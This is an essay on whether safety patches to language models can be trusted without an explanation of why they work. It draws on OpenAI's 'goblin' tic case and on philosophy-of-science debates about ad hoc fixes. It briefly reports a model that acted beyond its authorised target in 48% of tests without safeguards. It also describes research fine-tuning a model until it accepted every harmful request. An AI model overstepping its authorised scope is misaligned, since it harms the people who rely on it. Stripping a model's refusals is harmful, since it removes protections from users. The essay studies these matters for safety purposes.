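# Can Safety Patches on Learned AI Systems Be Trusted Without an Explanation of Why They Work?

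## What is a safety patch, and what would count as explaining one?

A safety patch is a correction that a developer adds to a trained AI system to remove an observed or potential failure without rebuilding the system. The term comes from software engineering, where a patch is a small repair released between major versions. An engineer who patches ordinary software has usually found the faulty lines and can say what they did wrong. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often show that a patch removes the failure in their tests but can't explain why it does. Whether anyone should rely on such a patch depends on what an explanation would add to the test results, which in turn depends on how these systems acquire their behavior.

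### How a learned system gets its behaviour

A programmer writes the rules of a conventional spam filter, such as blocking any message that contains a certain phrase. The developers of a learned system instead write a training procedure, which sets a very large collection of numbers called weights. Together, the weights determine what the system outputs for any input. In a language model, they turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Even small language models have billions of weights, and nobody chose them one by one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* quotes Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, as saying that "AI is grown, more than designed." A developer cannot open the file of weights and find the line for "refuse to help with a burglary".

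Training happens in stages. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest. The model predicts each next piece of an enormous quantity of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including abuse and bomb recipes. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with the answers a developer wants.

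In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, each output gets a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward may come from a person, another model or an automatic check. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, for instance, the company used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train a model that runs tests repeatedly until they pass. The reward depends on the result, not on how the model gets there. If high-scoring outputs share a feature that nobody asked for, training can strengthen that feature too.

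The system prompt, by contrast, is text that the developer places before the user's message, often describing a role, a tone or a list of prohibitions. It doesn't change the model's weights, so removing it leaves the model exactly as it was before.

### Where patches act

The simplest patch is an instruction, which a developer can add or delete in a minute. In April 2026, readers of the published code for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, found that the company had instructed its model GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures. The instruction makes an exception only where the creature "is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (Willison, 2026).

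Researchers can measure how well an instruction holds against habits that training has put into a model's weights. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model that refused every harmful request in their test, with or without a system prompt telling it to refuse. They fine-tuned the model until it accepted all of the requests. Adding the system prompt then reduced acceptance to 26.2%, so the instruction suppressed most of the trained habit but not all of it.

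Further training changes the model's weights. A developer who finds that a model explains how to pick a neighbour's lock may collect a few thousand such requests, pair each with a refusal, and fine-tune on the pairs. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method between fine-tuning and an instruction, which adds 50 "virtual tokens" before the user's text. These tokens are lists of numbers in the format the model uses for words, but they don't correspond to actual words, and training sets their values. Training first makes the patched model imitate the answers of a safer model, then makes it favour those answers over the original model's. The original weights stay frozen, and for one 7-billion-parameter model the patch adds 0.003% to the parameter count. On prompts held out from training, the patch cut toxic output substantially, while the instruction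 "Generate safe responses" achieved little.

A developer can also edit a model's internals directly, by changing chosen weights or overwriting the intermediate values the model computes. Zhao and colleagues overwrote intermediate values in models they had trained to mention goblins. At a single layer, they replaced each model's values with those that the same model without that training computes for the same input, and some of the models largely stopped mentioning goblins. They did this to find which part of the model produced the habit. A patch of the same kind would make the replacement every time the model ran.

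An outside filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads each request or draft answer and blocks those it classes as dangerous, such as a draft containing instructions for an explosive. The model behind the filter is unchanged and still faulty, so it matters whether a developer reports results with outer protections on or off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model, given a difficult or impossible task, goes beyond the target it is authorised to act on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. The 48% doesn't measure how often customers would have met the behaviour with the safeguards running.

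### What an explanation has to supply

To explain a patch, a developer needs to find out what caused the failure, how the patch acts on that cause, and where the patch will stop working. Knowing one of these doesn't mean knowing the others. A developer may know that a bad batch of training examples made a model rude, and add an instruction to be polite, without knowing how the instruction interacts with the batch's effect on the weights. Arif and colleagues' patch can be built without knowing the cause, since it copies the behavior of a safer model and would work the same way whatever had made the original model toxic. They did collect some evidence about its limits by testing the toxicity patch on a second set of prompts from a different source, where it also helped.

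Users usually most need to know a patch's limits, which are the hardest thing to learn from tests alone because tests cover only the conditions somebody thought to try. An explanation of what caused the problem and how the patch acts on that cause gives users a reason to expect certain behavior in untested conditions. The explanation is worth testing because that expectation can turn out false. Philosophers of science call a change ad hoc when it fits the known problem but has no independent support or new testable consequences, and an unexplained patch is open to the same criticism.

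A story that merely fits the facts does not supply any of this. When the Codex instruction came to light, people outside OpenAI began to guess at the reason for it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected some of the guesses. One was that models which strain to write well, without much understanding of good writing, fixate on one or two tricks, and a goblin makes a vivid metaphor. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* wondered instead whether a tester had met "gremlin" in its old engineering sense of a mysterious fault, had not known the usage, and had taken it for a malfunction. Both are sensible ideas. Neither came with a measurement that could have counted against it, so at that point they were rationales. An explanatory account, in contrast, is a statement of cause, mechanism and limits that has faced a test it could have failed. (For accounts that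 refer to a network's internal computations there is the further matter of whether they describe what the network in fact computes, which belongs to the field of interpretability.)

Trust also needs to be distinguished from confidence. Here, trusting a patch means relying on it with good reason over a stated range of conditions. Confidence is only a state of mind, and a good demonstration can produce it. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that standard evaluations and user preference signals had both missed the change, and the company had to withdraw the update. The people who approved it may well have been confident, but their tests did not cover what went wrong.

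The "stated range" is needed because the system under a patch can change. Wu and colleagues note that on 25 September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a version less prone to repeat itself, and kept the old name in the interface that other programs call. OpenAI warns in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that it changes its models continually, so figures for the same model may differ slightly from one publication to the next. A result on one version is evidence about the next only if there is reason to think the relevant parts stayed the same.

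### The goblin case

The creatures in the Codex instruction make a good first case because the stakes were low and OpenAI published an unusually full history of the failure. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Without a base rate, these increases do not show how often an ordinary user saw either word, and OpenAI did not find the level alarming at the time. The figures established that there was something to explain, but did not identify its cause.

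The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and this time OpenAI looked at where they came from. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" described a mentor who punctures pretension with playful language. Nerdy conversations produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as a response without the personality. OpenAI inferred that a general fashion in internet writing could not be responsible, since a fashion would have spread more evenly. The figures also count against the explanation based on misunderstood engineering slang, which gives no reason for the mentions to be concentrated in one personality.

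Still, knowing where a habit is concentrated doesn't explain what produced it. The model may have used creature words simply because the Nerdy prompt asks for whimsy. OpenAI therefore examined the training. During reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to the same task, and the investigators compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward that the company had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

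That is good evidence about cause, but the percentage only counts the datasets in which the creature answers scored higher, not how much higher they scored. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the word. An answer that mentioned a goblin may also have been more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the goblin. Repeating the training with that reward removed and everything else unchanged would separate the two, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

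Goblins also appeared in conversations where nobody had chosen Nerdy, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt. The investigators tracked creature words over the course of training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same relative proportion. OpenAI proposes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, the model produces the tic more often, and its answers then go into the fine-tuning data, which strengthens the habit. The investigators searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI concludes only that the evidence "suggests" the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

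Zhao and colleagues used controlled experiments to study how trained habits spread, with the goblins as one of four test habits. They trained small open models to use the word "Goblin" under one system prompt at a time, then measured how much the habit spread to other prompts. Their measure, narrowness, is the rate of the habit under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts, so a low figure means a wide spread. They hypothesize that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears when there is no system prompt, and that this persona influences the model's behaviour under every other prompt. Training that alters the default persona should therefore affect behaviour under all prompts, while training under a prompt that evokes a very different character should have little effect under other prompts.

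To test this, they measured how much the model's internal state with each prompt differed from its state with no prompt, before any fine-tuning. Across 120 fine-tuned models, larger differences were associated with narrower habits, with a mean correlation of 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other. They also intervened by training a model on goblins with no system prompt before training it under other prompts, which reduced average narrowness from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8.

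These experiments only partly match OpenAI's case. One of their prompts, "Playful Mentor", sounds much like Nerdy, and the goblin habit trained under it stayed mostly confined to that prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. This suggests that training under the Nerdy prompt alone might not have spread goblins throughout ChatGPT. OpenAI's loop could explain the spread, because it carried goblin-laden answers into general fine-tuning data, and Zhao and colleagues saw the habit spread when it was learned without a special prompt. But this explanation combines two studies of very different models, one trained on direct examples and the other on rewards, and nobody has tested it on a system of OpenAI's size.

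One of OpenAI's repairs was to retire the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4. Creature words then became less frequent in one version of that model. The patch removed an occasion for the habit but did not change the model's weights. It did not prevent the habit in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before anyone had found the cause.

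For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI fell back on the instruction, which appeared twice in the system prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. The instruction requires no theory of where goblins come from, and no one has shown how it interacts with the trained habit inside the model. It can work only where it is present. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* cites LMArena, a site where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one, which gave GPT-5.5 no such instruction and saw the creature words increase. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, for anyone who wanted the creatures back. It gave no count of goblins in Codex before and after the instruction, so we also don't know how well the instruction works where it is present.

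OpenAI's other repair was to training. It removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. This changes how later models are trained but doesn't patch any existing model. It is also the only one of the company's measures that follows from a finding about cause. The audit had identified the reward, and the search had found goblins in the fine-tuning data, where the filter should break the loop. OpenAI therefore has decent evidence about the cause and a believable explanation of how the repair acts on it. It says nothing about the repair's limits beyond expecting goblins to be less likely to appear too often or in the wrong place.

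*Where the goblins came from*, published in April 2026, does not report the outcome of the repair. It contains no count of creature words for any model trained afterwards. Later evidence does not supply this result. Wu and colleagues reviewed verbal tics up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. They observe that a note OpenAI published in September on the prose of two of its GPT-6 models states aims and shows selected examples, but does not give a general rate of tics.

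Counting goblins would not settle the matter either. The filter and the count both work on words, so a new model could score well because it had seen fewer goblins, even if some other reward still favoured the same sort of flourish in different vocabulary. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that lists of banned words can change the surface of a text without changing the judgments in it. They propose counting both how often an expression occurs and how often it occurs without good reason. The second count would not penalise justified mentions of frogs. And since OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, a fall in goblins would not show which change had produced it, or whether both were necessary.

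A comparison between models trained alike except for the repair, on the same prompts and with no instruction about creatures, would settle it. Zhao and colleagues made such a comparison for their own repair. They trained Qwen3-4B on goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", with and without a penalty for drifting from its pre-training answers when given no system prompt. The goblin rate under other prompts was 39.4% without the penalty and 4.5% with it, while the rate under the training prompt was 56.0% without it and 61.0% with it. They aimed to confine the habit rather than remove it, and the model is much smaller than GPT-5.5, but the paired figures show what the repair changed and what it didn't.

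## Why have ad hoc fixes failed in science, and when have they succeeded?

When OpenAI told Codex not to mention goblins, it was correcting a failure that had already happened. Scientists do something similar when an observation contradicts a theory and they add an assumption to remove the contradiction. Philosophers of science criticise some of these additions as ad hoc, but they disagree about what is wrong with them. This matters for safety patches because some of the suspected faults would make a patch unreliable, while others would only make it unsatisfying to a theorist.

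### What the charge means

In ordinary English, a thing is ad hoc if somebody made it for one particular purpose, so every safety patch is ad hoc in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) points out that this definition describes a person's motive, and it isn't obvious why a motive should count against a hypothesis. Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific theory must risk refutation by observation, called a hypothesis ad hoc only if a scientist introduced it to explain a particular difficulty and nobody could test it independently of that difficulty. Popper thought science should move towards theories that rule out more possible observations, and an addition that only explains away a known failure rules out nothing new.

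Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, thought that a single fix was too small to judge on its own. In his view, scientists work in research programmes, each with a "hard core" of central claims, such as Newton's laws, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, such as the number and masses of the planets. A failed prediction shows only that something in the combination is false, so scientists may keep the core and change the belt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of those predictions come true. A programme degenerates if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions fail. His example of degeneration was Marxism, whose defenders explained workers' rising living standards and the revolution in backward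 Russia only after they had happened.

Lakatos recognised three ways for a hypothesis to be ad hoc. It may make no new predictions, which was Popper's complaint. It may make new predictions that nobody has confirmed. Or it may fall outside the research programme's own plan for dealing with anomalies, which in Newton's case included looking for an unseen body whenever a planet departed from its predicted orbit. Popper condemned the defence of refuted theories by ad hoc assumptions, but Lakatos thought it could be rational to put a problem into temporary "quarantine" and carry on, as Niels Bohr did with a model of the atom whose basic assumptions contradicted each other. On Lakatos's view, the verdict on a fix therefore depends partly on what happens later.

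The philosopher Jarrett Leplin, writing in 1975, treated calling a hypothesis ad hoc as a criticism of the theory it is meant to rescue. His conditions for an ad hoc hypothesis include that it has no evidence beyond the experiment that prompted it, no use elsewhere and no theoretical support, and that the theory has other problems connected with the one the hypothesis addresses. On his account, an ad hoc fix hides problems in a theory that needs rebuilding. Schindler objects in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* (2018) that a theory may have only one known problem and still receive an ad hoc fix.

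On Schindler's own coherence-based account, a hypothesis introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it, even if independent evidence supports it. For example, a creationist might explain fossils as objects that God placed in the rocks to test our faith. Because the claim covers all fossils, each new find would arguably support it, yet it would still be blatantly ad hoc. In a more serious example, physicists complained that the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their masses, required them to insert too many values by hand and involved an unexplained fine-tuning. The discovery of the Higgs particle resolved none of these complaints, so Schindler concludes that the mechanism may well remain ad hoc.

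Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, argues that ad hoc solutions are flawed because they fail to explain. For example, in August 1951 at least five people died after eating bread in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit, which contradicts the theory that all bread nourishes. One could amend the theory to "all bread nourishes, except the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit in August 1951". The exception is true, and any acceptable theory has to allow for it, but it doesn't explain why this bread was different. A better amendment is that the bread contained ergot, which is a poison, and that poisoned bread does not nourish. Smid defines a solution as ad hoc if it doesn't diagnose how the problem arose or isn't backed by a good explanation, provided that it is reasonable to demand both.

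These accounts disagree about a fix that has passed an independent test but that nobody can explain. Popper would have no further objection to it and Lakatos would have few, while Schindler and Smid could still call it ad hoc. A safety patch that does well on new test cases for unknown reasons is such a fix. Some philosophers conclude that calling something "ad hoc" only expresses taste. Schindler replies that scientists could then patch any theory at will and nobody could object, since an ad hoc addition can reconcile any theory with any observation.

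### Epicycles

Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it moves backward for some weeks and then resumes its course. Claudius Ptolemy, an astronomer in second-century Alexandria, reproduced this motion by placing the planet on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels along a larger circle around the Earth. When the planet is on the part of the epicycle nearest the Earth, it moves backward faster than the centre carries it forward.

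If complex numbers represent positions in a plane, a large circle of radius R with one epicycle of radius r gives the path z(t) = R·e^(iΩt) + r·e^(iωt), where Ω and ω are the speeds of rotation. Each further epicycle adds a term of the same form, with its own radius, speed and starting angle. If all the speeds are whole-number multiples of one basic speed, the sum is a Fourier series, and with enough terms it can approximate almost any repeating path, including a square. A close fit from many epicycles is therefore weak evidence that planets ride on circles, since epicycles could have fitted nearly any other periodic motion too.

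The mathematical warning is sound, but the story that medieval astronomers used this freedom to pile epicycle on epicycle until the system became absurd is largely legend. The historian Owen Gingerich recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, which European astronomers used to calculate planetary positions in the later Middle Ages, and found that Ptolemy's original scheme, with one epicycle per planet, was enough to produce them. Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre in 1543, used many epicycles himself. Schindler notes that Gingerich even doubted that anyone can settle how many epicycles either system contains.

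Copernicus objected to a different ad hoc rule, the one for Venus and Mercury. Venus never appears more than about 47 degrees from the Sun, and Mercury never more than 28. Ptolemaic astronomers got this result by requiring the centres of both planets' epicycles to stay on the line between Earth and Sun, but their theory gave no reason for this. In Copernicus's system, the limits follow from the layout, because both planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit. But his system also needed an ad hoc fix. If the Earth moves, the nearer stars should appear to shift during the year, and nobody could see them do so. Copernicus assumed that the stars were much farther away than people had thought. This assumption clashed with the accepted science of the time, but it was correct, and astronomers first measured the shift in 1838.

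### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had departed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France each worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, looked where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune within about one degree of the predicted place. Schindler, following Leplin, finds no evidence that astronomers at the time thought the hypothesis of a new planet was ad hoc, though philosophers have often presented it as an ad hoc hypothesis that the discovery justified. Newton's theory itself gave astronomers a good reason to suspect another body.

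Le Verrier then tried the same approach on Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun, its perihelion, moves slowly around the Sun, and in 1859 he reported that it moved faster than predicted by 38 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree. He proposed one or more undiscovered bodies inside Mercury's orbit, and soon accepted a country doctor's report that he had seen such a planet cross the Sun. Astronomers called it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, especially during eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounts for the extra motion, by then measured at about 43 arcseconds a century, without a new planet.

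The definitions do not distinguish the Neptune and Vulcan proposals as they stood before anyone had looked for the planets. Both rested on one discrepancy in one orbit, followed from the standard Newtonian way of handling such discrepancies, and predicted where observers would find a planet. Vulcan also came with a diagnosis and a respectable explanation, so on Smid's account it was false but not ad hoc. The earlier success with Neptune made it easier to believe. A good explanation of a patch therefore needs testing as much as the patch does. Like the astronomers who had found Neptune, a developer who has fixed one failure by adding examples to the training data has a reason for confidence when the next failure looks alike, but that reason is just as weak if the second failure has a different cause.

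Astronomers knew for decades that Newton's theory did not fully account for Mercury's orbit, but they kept using it, and Lakatos thought they were right to do so until a better theory arrived. They knew where the theory went wrong and by how much, so the unexplained error did little harm to their calculations for other planets. Keeping a flawed system in use is much easier to defend when its errors have been located and measured.

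### The Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction

Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the ether, and that the Earth moves through it at some speed v. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect this motion. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two perpendicular arms of equal length L and recombined them. According to the ether theory, light takes (2L/c)/(1 − v²/c²) to travel out and back along the direction of motion, where c is the speed of light, and a slightly shorter time, (2L/c)/√(1 − v²/c²), to travel out and back across it. Rotating the apparatus should have revealed this difference, but they found almost none.

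George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently suggested that moving bodies shrink along their direction of travel by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). Multiplying the longer time by this factor makes the two times equal. At the Earth's orbital speed, the shrinkage is about five parts in a billion, which would shorten the Earth's diameter by about six centimetres.

Popper gave the contraction as an example of a hypothesis with no independently testable consequence, but the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1959 that it had one. The contraction hides the motion completely only if the arms have the same length. With arms of lengths L₁ and L₂, a time difference of 2(L₁ − L₂)/(c√(1 − v²/c²)) remains, and it should vary as the Earth's speed through the ether changes. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for this variation with an apparatus that had unequal arms, and reported in 1932 that they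 had not found it. So the hypothesis was testable and, taken by itself, false. Popper conceded the point but maintained that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's special theory of relativity.

Physicists had disliked the contraction long before this result. To derive it, Lorentz had to assume that motion affects the forces between molecules as it affects electrical forces, and he admitted that there was no reason to assume this. The historian Gerald Holton found that nobody at the time argued that testing the contraction's further predictions should decide whether to accept it. Smid infers that physicists objected to the lack of a good explanation. Lorentz's diagnosis of the failed experiment was that the apparatus shrinks, but he had no satisfactory account of why anything should shrink.

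Grünbaum refuted Popper's description of the case, but his argument doesn't save the contraction hypothesis. Michelson and Morley had varied the orientation of their apparatus, and the hypothesis removed the discrepancy for every orientation. It failed when Kennedy and Thorndike used arms of unequal length and let the apparatus's speed vary. Turning the apparatus, however many times, would not have revealed this problem. The contraction formula survives in special relativity, where it describes how measured length depends on the observer's motion. Special relativity also includes a change in the rate of clocks, and the two effects together account for both experiments.

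### Pauli's neutrino

In beta decay, a form of radioactivity, an atomic nucleus emits an electron. The nucleus loses a fixed amount of energy, so physicists expected all the electrons from a given kind of nucleus to carry the same energy. But they measured a continuous spread, from almost nothing up to the expected amount. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the exact conservation of energy. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that the nucleus also emits a light, uncharged particle, which carries off the missing energy undetected.

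Proposing a nearly undetectable particle with exactly the energy missing in beta decay looks highly suspicious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on prediction, the hypothesis counts as an ad hoc rescue on Leplin's account, but it was correct. Enrico Fermi called the particle the neutrino and made it part of a theory of beta decay that gave the shape of the energy spread. In 1956, Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos (strictly, antineutrinos) from a nuclear reactor.

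For about a quarter of a century, physicists relied on a particle that no one had detected. Fermi's theory gave them a reason to, because it used the neutrino for more than balancing the energy in the cases that had prompted the idea. Similarly, to fit measurements of the radiation from hot bodies, Max Planck assumed that they emit energy in discrete amounts. He was unhappy with the assumption, and Schindler observes that physicists then worked for decades to find a theory that gave good reasons for it. In such cases, the ad hoc fix was a placeholder that marked where an explanation was missing. We can't estimate how often ad hoc fixes succeed from these famous cases, because historians have less reason to write about the many forgettable fixes that turned out wrong.

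### Prediction against accommodation

Fitting a hypothesis to results already known is called accommodation, and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it supports a hypothesis less than successful prediction does. William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such predictions impress only the ignorant. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes gave a more useful reply. He observed that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data often have some other reason for it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, strengthens the hypothesis.

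At one extreme, Ronald Giere argued that evidence gives no support to a theory built to fit it, because such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn that holds black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws 1,000 tickets, replacing each one, gets 300 black, and proposes that about 30% of the tickets are black. The data strongly support this hypothesis even though it was built from them. This is legitimate because we already understand how drawing from an urn works and needed the data only to fill in one number.

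Patrick Maher's thought experiment supports giving more credit to a hypothesis that predicted the evidence than to one fitted to it afterwards. One person sees the results of 99 coin tosses, recites them and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts the same 100 results before any toss, and the first 99 prove correct. Both now have the same hypothesis and the same evidence for it, but most of us would bet on the second person's hundredth toss. The probability of guessing 99 fair tosses is less than one in 10²⁹, so the second person is far more likely to have a reliable method than to have been lucky. The first person had already seen the 99 results, so reciting them is no evidence of such a method.

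Howson's urn and Maher's coins are compatible if successful prediction matters only as a sign of something else, such as a sound method, a position called weak predictivism. On this view, the failures that prompted a patch can support it, provided that the developer had few ways to make the patch fit them and some independent understanding of the system.

### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest a statistical reason for distrusting accommodation. Measurements contain noise, accidental variation that will not recur in the same form. A sufficiently flexible model can fit the noise along with the underlying pattern, which makes its predictions less accurate. They tentatively propose that accommodation is a bad method only when its users fail to guard against overfitting.

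In the extreme case, a polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass exactly through any n data points, as Fitelson and Sharber point out in *Some Remarks on the Model Selection Problem*. With ten points, a ninth-degree curve is guaranteed to fit perfectly, whatever the points are, but it may swing wildly between and beyond them.

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought a remedy from statistics into this debate in 1994. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike had shown how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its fit to old data. One takes the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the observed data, and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters:

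Akaike's score = log-likelihood − number of parameters

A higher score is better. The subtraction corrects for fitting noise. In a large sample, adjusting one parameter to the data raises the log-likelihood, on average, about half a unit above what the parameter's true value would give, because the adjustment partly fits the noise. New data have different noise, so on them the adjusted value scores, on average, about half a unit below the true value. The fit to the old data therefore overstates the expected fit to new data by about one unit per parameter.

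In an invented example, a researcher fits a straight line and a ninth-degree curve to the same measurements. The line has three parameters (its slope, its height and the size of the scatter around it) and a log-likelihood of −52. The curve has eleven parameters (ten coefficients and the scatter) and a log-likelihood of −48. The curve fits better, making the data about 55 times as probable. But subtracting one for each parameter gives the line a score of −55 and the curve −59, so the line should predict better. The curve would have scored higher only if its eight extra parameters had improved the log-likelihood by more than eight.

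The case against the curve is stronger when there are few data. A standard correction for small samples adds k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the penalty, where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. If the invented sample has 20 points, the line's score falls only to −55.75, while the curve's falls to −75.5. A developer who designs an elaborate correction around a handful of reported incidents has similar reason to worry that it is too complex for the data, even if nobody can calculate the penalty.

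Two objections limit what we can conclude from counting parameters. The philosopher John Norton argues in *Model Selection* that simplicity has no general power to make a hypothesis credible, and that appeals to it are indirect appeals to background facts. We prefer a straight line when we have some reason to expect a steady trend, but we would reject one for tides, which rise and fall. The second objection comes from machine learning. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses a finding by the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and others that some models fit noisy training data exactly and still predict new data well, which is called benign overfitting. The finding is surprising only if we expect simpler models to generalise better, and the rule of counting parameters is based on that expectation.

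So we can't simply apply Akaike's score to safety patches. The virtual tokens in Arif and colleagues' patch contain roughly 200,000 adjustable numbers, and a penalty of 200,000 would be meaningless. The patch's success on a second set of prompts is much better evidence that it did more than fit its training examples. A written instruction has no adjustable numbers, but a developer who tries forty wordings and keeps the one that best removes the known failures has also fitted the instruction to those failures. The flexibility that matters is the range of patches the developer would have been willing to adopt, and a finished patch doesn't show that range.

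### From theories to patches

Some of the philosophers' objections to ad hoc fixes lose their force when applied to patches, because a patch is supposed to work rather than to be true, as a scientific theory is. Copernicus compared Ptolemaic astronomy to a monster assembled from the well-drawn limbs of different models. A navigator who only wanted to know where Mars would be next month could ignore this complaint as long as the tables were accurate. Similarly, the instruction that keeps goblins out of Codex's responses isn't a claim about anything, so users can benefit from it without believing it.

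The overfitting argument, by contrast, applies in full to a patch, because it concerns predictive accuracy rather than truth. Akaike's score estimates accuracy on new data, and a false model can score better than a true one if it predicts better. Hitchcock and Sober discuss what their analysis means for instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction. Someone who cares only about whether a patch works still needs it to work next month, on requests that nobody has sent yet.

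The objection to fixes without an independent check also applies to machine learning. In *Objectivity in Confirmation*, Votsis quotes the philosopher John Worrall's complaint that one can build any core idea into a system with the right empirical consequences. A developer can just as easily find some change that removes a listed set of failures. To escape the complaint, the developer can use the supposed cause of the failures to predict something that played no part in designing the patch. If the reward for a playful style produced the mentions of goblins, removing it should also reduce other ornaments that the reward favoured, including words that OpenAI did not filter. The instruction to avoid mentioning creatures yields no comparable prediction.

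Patches are easier to test than theories, because a developer can run the same model with and without a patch on thousands of prompts. Le Verrier could not remove Neptune to see whether the irregularities in Uranus's orbit disappeared. But patches also face less stable conditions. Akaike's reasoning assumes that new data come from the same source as the old. This held well for the solar system, but it holds less well for safety patches, because users look for gaps in them and developers replace the underlying model. A patch may therefore fail on new cases even if it did not overfit the old ones, and no penalty for complexity protects against that.

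How a developer reports the evidence also matters. *State of the field* discusses a scientist who has already gathered her data and then announces the results as a prediction. Our sense that she is cheating suggests that we think prediction gives more support. A company makes the same false claim when it adjusts a patch until it passes a set of tests and then presents those tests as an independent check. Yet failures known before the patch also have an advantage as evidence. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data a theory was built to fit are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated than data it predicted. Users had complained about GPT-5.1's manner before OpenAI had a repair to advertise, whereas a developer who writes the test after the patch can choose cases that suit it, even without meaning to.

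Lakatos's advice to judge a sequence of fixes may be the most useful part of the philosophy for developers. Among OpenAI's measures against the goblins, only the change to training implied a prediction about future models. That meets Lakatos's requirement that a fix make a new prediction, but without published counts from those models, it doesn't meet his requirement that the prediction be confirmed. Leplin would ask whether goblins, flattery and other verbal tics are connected symptoms of training on rewards. If they are, patching each one separately would leave the common problem in place.

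Smid's proviso that the demand for an explanation must be reasonable also matters here. Few people need the goblins explained before they accept an instruction that suppresses them, because a failure only produces an odd metaphor. The demand is harder to call unreasonable when the patch is meant to stop a model from giving instructions for a weapon. Even then, a developer with nothing better may have to release the unexplained patch first and treat it as Lakatos treated an anomaly in quarantine, keeping a record of what remains unexplained while people work on the cause.

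## When have remedies been reliable before anyone could explain them?

Doctors have used some drugs successfully for decades without anyone knowing how they worked, and have also killed patients with drugs they thought they understood. Medical history therefore helps show what can justify relying on an unexplained remedy and what goes wrong when people rely on one too much.

### The case against demanding explanations

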